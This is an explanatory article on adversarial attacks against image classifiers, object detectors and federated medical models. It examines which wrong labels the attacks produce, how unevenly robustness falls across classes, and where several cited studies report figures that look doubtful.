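Suppose a network classifies a photograph of a cat and outputs logits of 4.0 for "cat", 2.5 for "dog" and −1 for "ship". An attacker lowers the cat logit and raises the dog logit by the same amount.

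| Change to each logit | Cat | Dog | Margin | Label | Softmax probability of that label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Cat | 81% |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | Cat | 62% |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | −0.5 | Dog | 62% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 5.5 | −4.5 | Dog | 99% |

The label changes once each logit has moved by 0.75, so a shift of 1.0 in each causes a marginal error and a shift of 3.0 causes a confident one.

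Softmax confidence is not a reliable way to detect an attack, because it depends only on the gaps between the logits, which the attacker controls. A system that refers every prediction below 80% confidence to a person would catch the marginal error but accept the confident one. Raising the threshold to 90% would also refer the correct prediction on the clean image, and the system would still accept "dog" at 99%.

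The network's confidence in its errors depends partly on when the attack stops. FGSM uses its whole budget, while other attacks stop soon after the label changes. *Impact of White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Podder and Ghosh, 2024) compares several attacks on MNIST. JSMA tries to change as few pixels as possible, and BIM is PGD without the random start. The last column below is exp(−loss), the geometric mean of the probability that the network gave the correct class.

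| Attack | Accuracy | Average loss | Typical probability of the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 7.5% | 0.975 | 38% |
| FGSM | 10% | 3.08 | 4.6% |
| BIM | 2% | 16.5 | Below 0.00001% |

The network had similar accuracy under JSMA and FGSM, but its errors under JSMA were much closer to the decision boundary. The C&W and DeepFool results look like failed or badly configured attacks. C&W left accuracy at 97.7%, although it usually defeats undefended networks, and DeepFool distorted the images far more than a small perturbation would. Despite the paper's title, the network it describes for MNIST has one hidden dense layer and no convolution.

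Podder and Ghosh used a network with three convolutional layers for CIFAR-10. FGSM lowered its accuracy to 12% and raised its average loss to 6.35. Giving all ten classes equal probability would produce a loss of only 2.30, so the network usually gave the correct class a very low probability. A few extreme losses can distort an average, but Goodfellow and colleagues also measured high confidence in the wrong answers that FGSM caused.

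### Errors that land in a similar class

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network assigns any wrong label. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, examined which labels result when these attacks transfer between networks. They used five convolutional networks and two vision transformers, and kept only the 19,025 photographs that all seven classified correctly. The PGD and C&W attacks produced 289,244 adversarial examples that also fooled a network other than the one they were computed on.

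In 71% of these cases, the new label was already among the victim model's five most likely classes for the clean photograph. The correct class ranked first, so most errors fell into the four most likely of the 999 wrong classes. In 60% of cases, they fell into the two most likely.

Because ImageNet arranges its classes in a hierarchy, Ozbulak and colleagues could count how often an adversarial image of one animal was classified as another animal of the same kind. The last column below gives the expected share if every wrong class were equally likely.

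| Group | Classes in the group | Errors that stayed in the group | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and other canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Cats and other felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Spiders and other arachnids | 9 | 52.3% | 0.8% |

Canines have the highest percentage partly because ImageNet has so many dog breeds. Relative to chance, the effect is much stronger for felines and arachnids.

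An attack's success rate usually counts every changed label equally, even if the network already considered the new label likely. If an attack changes 60% of labels and 71% of the new labels come from the network's original top five, only about 17% of all images receive a label from outside those five. Ozbulak and colleagues ask whether mistaking one brown dog breed for another should count as much as misreading a road sign. They recommend that researchers report the categories of errors as well as their number.

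However, a likely wrong class can still be a harmful one. Melanoma may be the most likely wrong class for a benign mole, and vice versa, and in a two-class task every error falls into the top two. The results also cover only transferred examples, and PGD used an ℓ∞ budget of 38/255, nearly five times the common 8/255.

An attack that applies one pattern to every image can produce a different distribution of errors. At the weaker of two strengths, Warnecke and Rieck's image filters most often produced the label "window screen". At the stronger level, the most common label was "swing" (20%), and none of the top five labels were among the top five at the weaker level. The filter's texture seems to matter more here than what the photograph shows.

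### Targeted errors

A targeted attacker chooses the wrong class t in advance and changes the pixels to lower the loss for t:

δ = −ε · sign(∇ₓ L(w, x, t))

This is harder if t's logit starts far below the others. In the example, the ship logit has to exceed both the dog and cat logits, so it must rise by more than 3.5 if the dog logit stays at 2.5. If the attacker raises the ship logit and lowers the cat logit by 3.0 each, the logits become 1.0 for cat, 2.5 for dog and 2.0 for ship. The model then misclassifies the image as "dog" instead of the attacker's target, "ship".

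Many of the errors that Ozbulak and colleagues counted fell in similar classes, possibly because only part of the perturbation worked on the victim network. Their attacks aimed at a chosen class on the source network, and they counted an untargeted success when the victim's label was neither that class nor the correct one. A partly effective perturbation may lower the correct class's logit enough to cause an error without raising the target's logit above those of the closest competing classes. Ozbulak and colleagues note that targeted attacks transfer far less often than untargeted ones.

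With the network's own weights, an attacker can reach the chosen class with near certainty, as in the attack that shifted ResNet-50's class-related units.

### Lost confidence

Moving the example's logits by 0.5 each lowers confidence in "cat" from 81% to 62% without changing the label. Under robust accuracy, this counts as a success for the network. One of Vargas and Su's failed one-pixel attacks also lowered confidence without changing the label.

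A perturbation that only lowers a model's confidence can still do harm if another system uses the probability, even if the predicted label stays correct. If a clinic sends every scan with confidence below 80% to a specialist, an attacker could overload the specialist without causing any wrong labels. A test for this failure would have to report how many correct predictions fall below the threshold, as well as how many labels change.

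### Uneven failure across classes

An average robust accuracy can hide classes that have almost no protection. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports average and worst-class accuracy for adversarially trained networks under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Dataset and network | Average accuracy under attack | Worst class |
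|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18-layer residual network | 47.4% | 12.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 18-layer residual network | 22.8% | 1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, wide residual network | 31.3% | 0% |

The attack increases an unevenness between classes that already exists. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the first network averaged 82.7% and scored 55.8% on its worst class, a gap of 27 points. Under attack, the gap grew to 34 points, even though the average fell by more than a third.

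Cat is often the least robust class. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) found cat and deer the most vulnerable classes in a ResNet-18 under 100-step PGD. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) scored 17 robust CIFAR-10 models by class. Cat scored lowest in 13 and dog in the other four, while automobile scored highest in ten. The models were trained with several methods, which suggests that the cause lies mainly in the images. Cats and dogs look alike, so models can easily confuse them.

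The score is about 1.25 times the gap between the network's confidence in the correct class and in the most likely other class, and misclassified inputs score zero. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala treat it as a lower bound on the ℓ2 perturbation that could change the label. It cannot be a guaranteed bound for these networks, because rescaling the logits doubled one model's average score from 0.126 to 0.252 without changing any label. The scores are more useful for comparing classes within a model, and they do not measure accuracy under attack.

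Shah, Visavadiya and Padala also conclude that more robust models treat classes less equally, but this depends on how one measures inequality. In one high-scoring model, automobile scored 0.654 and cat 0.335, a gap of 0.319. In a low-scoring model, truck scored 0.258 and dog 0.024, a smaller gap of 0.234. But the best class scored about twice as high as the worst in the first model and about 11 times as high in the second. The five CIFAR-10 models with the highest overall scores also had the five lowest Gini coefficients in the paper, meaning they had the least inequality relative to the average.

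Training can reduce the unevenness between classes. Jin and colleagues use a confusion matrix, which records how often the network gives images of class j the wrong label i. Column j adds up to the error rate for class j, so the largest column sum is the worst-class error. With ten classes, this sum is at most √10 (about 3.2) times the matrix's spectral norm. In a million random matrices it averaged 1.06 times the norm, so lowering the norm should usually lower the worst-class error.

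They added a penalty on this norm and fine-tuned a wide residual network for two passes through the data. Its worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 23.2% to 36.3%, and its average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 53.5%. In a network that started with a higher average accuracy, worst-class accuracy rose from 25.8% to 37.0%, but the average fell by 1.5 points. An older approach gives more weight to the classes that do worst on training images. Jin and colleagues found that these are not always the classes that do worst on test images, so the extra weight can go to the wrong class.

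### Missed cases and false alarms

In a task with two classes, such as "tumour" and "healthy", one of the two possible errors is usually more harmful than the other. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 scans show a tumour. Accuracy is 95% if an attacked model misses every tumour but classifies the healthy scans correctly, and it is also 95% if the model finds every tumour but raises 50 false alarms. The share of tumours missed and the share of healthy scans flagged therefore have to be reported separately.

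Untargeted FGSM raises the loss for the true label, so it pushes tumour scans towards "healthy" and healthy scans towards "tumour". A real attacker may want only one of these errors, such as a missed detection to hide a network intrusion, or false alarms to make operators ignore their alarm system.

Summary scores can hide this difference. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) attacked a convolutional network that sorts traffic into benign traffic and four types of intrusion. With FGSM at ε = 0.1, the F1 score for benign traffic fell from nearly perfect to about 0.2, while the score for brute-force intrusions remained relatively stable. F1 combines precision, P (the share of records labelled benign that really are), with recall, R (the share of benign records that the network recognises):

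F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose there are 90 benign records. If the network recognises only ten of them and labels nothing else benign, F1 is 0.2, with 80 false alarms and no missed intrusions. If it recognises all 90 but also labels 720 intrusions benign, F1 is again 0.2, with no false alarms and 720 missed intrusions. The low score shows that the network handled benign traffic badly, but not whether it raised false alarms or missed intrusions.

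### Errors in object detection

For each object it finds, an object detector outputs a box, a class and often an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains any object. An attack can therefore make the detector miss an object, report one that isn't there, mislabel one or misplace its box.

*TOG* (2020) describes a family of attacks that produce the first three errors by changing the goal of the same gradient procedure:

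- To make objects vanish, the attacker lowers the detector's loss for an answer with no objects.
- To invent objects, the attacker raises the loss for the detector's original answer, which produces many false boxes.
- To mislabel objects, the attacker lowers the loss for the original boxes with wrong class names.

According to *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020), the first two attacks use the gradient of the objectness loss because that part of the loss most influences whether the detector reports an object. An object can therefore go undetected even if the network would still have classified it correctly.

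A misplaced box has the right class but overlaps the object too little. A common rule requires the area shared by the predicted and true boxes to be at least half the area they cover together. If a detector shifts a 100 × 100 box sideways by 50 pixels, the shared area is 5,000 square pixels and the combined area is 15,000, so the overlap is a third and the detection fails. A box this size can shift sideways by about 33 pixels before it fails, and a box ten pixels wide by about three.

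*LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) measured how much these errors reduced a detector's performance on clean drone photographs. Missed objects lowered average precision by 10.2 points and false detections on the background lowered it by 6.4, the two largest losses from any type of error. The measurement did not include an attack, so it shows only where this detector was already weak. An attacker might find those weaknesses easier to exploit, but that is an inference.

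### Classes that a client rarely sees

All these errors can occur in any network, but federated training can change which classes they affect. *CalFAT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest measurements. It divided CIFAR-10 among five clients with strongly skewed class mixes (α = 0.1), so each client had few or no images of some classes. Each client started with the same well-trained network and made one pass of adversarial training over its own data. *CalFAT* then tested each client's network on every class, using 20-step PGD.

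The table shows the results for FedGAIRAT, the best earlier method in the comparison. The last column shows the average for CalFAT, the paper's method.

| Client | Best class under attack | Classes below 1%, clean images | Classes below 1%, under attack | Average under attack | Average under attack, CalFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ship, 87% | 6 | 6 | 13.7% | 28.1% |
| 2 | Frog, 83% | 7 | 7 | 17.5% | 28.3% |
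| 3 | Aeroplane, 67% | 6 | 6 | 18.5% | 26.6% |
| 4 | Truck, 94% | 6 | 7 | 14.2% | 28.1% |
| 5 | Deer, 98% | 7 | 7 | 11.6% | 24.4% |

One training pass over skewed data made every client's network almost useless on at least six of the ten classes. The attack caused little of this, because nearly all those classes were already below 1% accuracy on clean images. Some individual figures are doubtful, but the overall pattern is too strong to depend on them. For example, client 5 scored 97.6% on attacked images of deer but only 77.5% on clean ones, and an attack should not improve accuracy on the same images.

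In *FedCC* (2026), client networks trained with FedAvg on strongly skewed data classified 60.0% of clean images correctly when the test set had the client's own class mix, but only 10.1% when it had the overall class mix. A client that tests its network only on its own data could overlook this failure.

CalFAT corrects the bias by adding the logarithm of each class's local share to its logit during training. If 90% of a client's images show deer and 1% show cats, this lowers the cat logit by 4.5 relative to the deer logit. To classify cats correctly, the network has to learn a cat logit high enough to offset this reduction. The adjustment is not applied at test time, so the network no longer favours deer merely because they were common. No CalFAT client had a class that made up less than 1% of its images.

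Correcting the class bias with CalFAT made the averaged network much more accurate on clean images but barely more accurate under AutoAttack, the strongest attack. On clean images, CalFAT reached 64.7%, compared with 47.0% for FedAvg with ordinary adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, CalFAT scored 22.9% and FedAvg 22.5%.

Chen and colleagues measured accuracy by class for the clients' networks but not for the averaged network. Averaging may cancel some of the bias, since each client favours different classes. Classes that are rare across all clients would probably still have the lowest accuracy, though this is inferred, not directly measured.

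### Different errors and shared errors

Clients with personalised networks are likely to make different errors on the same image. The table above supports this indirectly, because client 1 did best on ships and client 5 on deer, so one might label a perturbed cat "ship" and the other "deer". None of the measurements here show which wrong label each client gives to the same perturbed image. Studies of transfer between clients report how often an attack succeeds, but not whether the fooled networks give the same wrong label.

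When all clients use one global network and process images identically, a perturbed image that causes an error at one client causes the same error at every other. If five hospitals had unrelated networks, each with a 60% chance of misclassifying a perturbed image, all five would misclassify it only about 8% of the time. With a shared network, all five would misclassify it 60% of the time, and checking the image with another hospital's copy would not reveal the error. The same is true of a centrally trained network that a company installs at five hospitals. Real networks trained separately would fall between the two figures because an attack that works on one network often works on others.

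### Errors in a federated medical model

*Secure yet fragile* (Fime, Samiha and colleagues, 2026) studied medical images with CLIP, a model that links pictures with text. Its image encoder was a vision transformer (ViT-B/32), not a convolutional network. Five clients, each with a different dominant class, trained only a small classifier on top of the frozen encoder. All clients therefore had the same layers up to the embedding, and any difference in robustness had to come from the classifier.

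The study compared FedAvg, FedProx, FedBN and FedPer. In FedPer, each client keeps its own final classifier. These are the results for organ scans under the weakest PGD attack.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Reported attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 90.1% | 77.0% | 13.6% |
| FedProx | 76.1% | 5.6% | 86.7% |
| FedBN | 72.9% | 2.8% | 92.3% |
| FedPer | 40.8% | 0.8% | 77.1% |

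The attack success rates are consistent with counting every image whose label changed, including those the network had already misclassified. FedPer classified only 40.8% of its images correctly before the attack, so the 77.1% success rate against it must include many changes from one wrong label to another. FedPer and FedBN both lost nearly all their correct predictions, although the lower success rate against FedPer makes it seem more resistant.

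Fime and colleagues ran three iterative attacks at three strengths on three datasets, making 27 tests for each method. The success rate exceeded 90% in 26 tests for FedBN and in five for FedPer, whose other results were mostly between 75% and 90%. Three of those five come from attacks at the highest strength on organ scans, where FedPer's figures are identical to FedBN's for every attack, which looks like a copying error.

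The ranking changed when the clients trained the whole model. Under the strongest PGD attack on organ scans, FedBN kept 89.3% accuracy and FedAvg only 2.4%. The FedAvg result probably reflects failed training more than vulnerability, because its accuracy was only 5.2% under the weakest attack, which changed just 8.8% of labels. If the attack success rate counts all changed labels, FedAvg's accuracy before the attack was at most 14%. FedBN's 89.3% is surprisingly high for a network without adversarial training. The attack may have been too weak, because its ten steps of 0.003 could move a pixel value by only 0.03 from its starting point, while the attack's limit was 0.05.

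Average accuracy can hide a complete failure on most classes, as one of the defences in the study illustrates. Test-time counter-attack adds a second perturbation to each image, meant to undo the first. On images of kidney cells, FedAvg with this defence was exactly 32.07% accurate under all four attacks at all three strengths. The most likely explanation is that the network gave almost every image the same label. It would then be right on one class and wrong on all the others, whatever the attacker did. On organ scans, the same defence lowered FedAvg's accuracy under the weakest PGD attack from 77.0% to 21.0%, although Fime and colleagues describe it as partly restoring accuracy.

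The study has no centrally trained model for comparison, so it cannot show whether federated training caused these errors. Fime and colleagues attribute the damage to perturbations that spread from one client to the others when the server averages the weights. The evasion attacks changed only the images given to a trained model, so averaging could not have spread the perturbations. The study's separate backdoor tests do involve spread through averaging, because a client corrupts the training itself.
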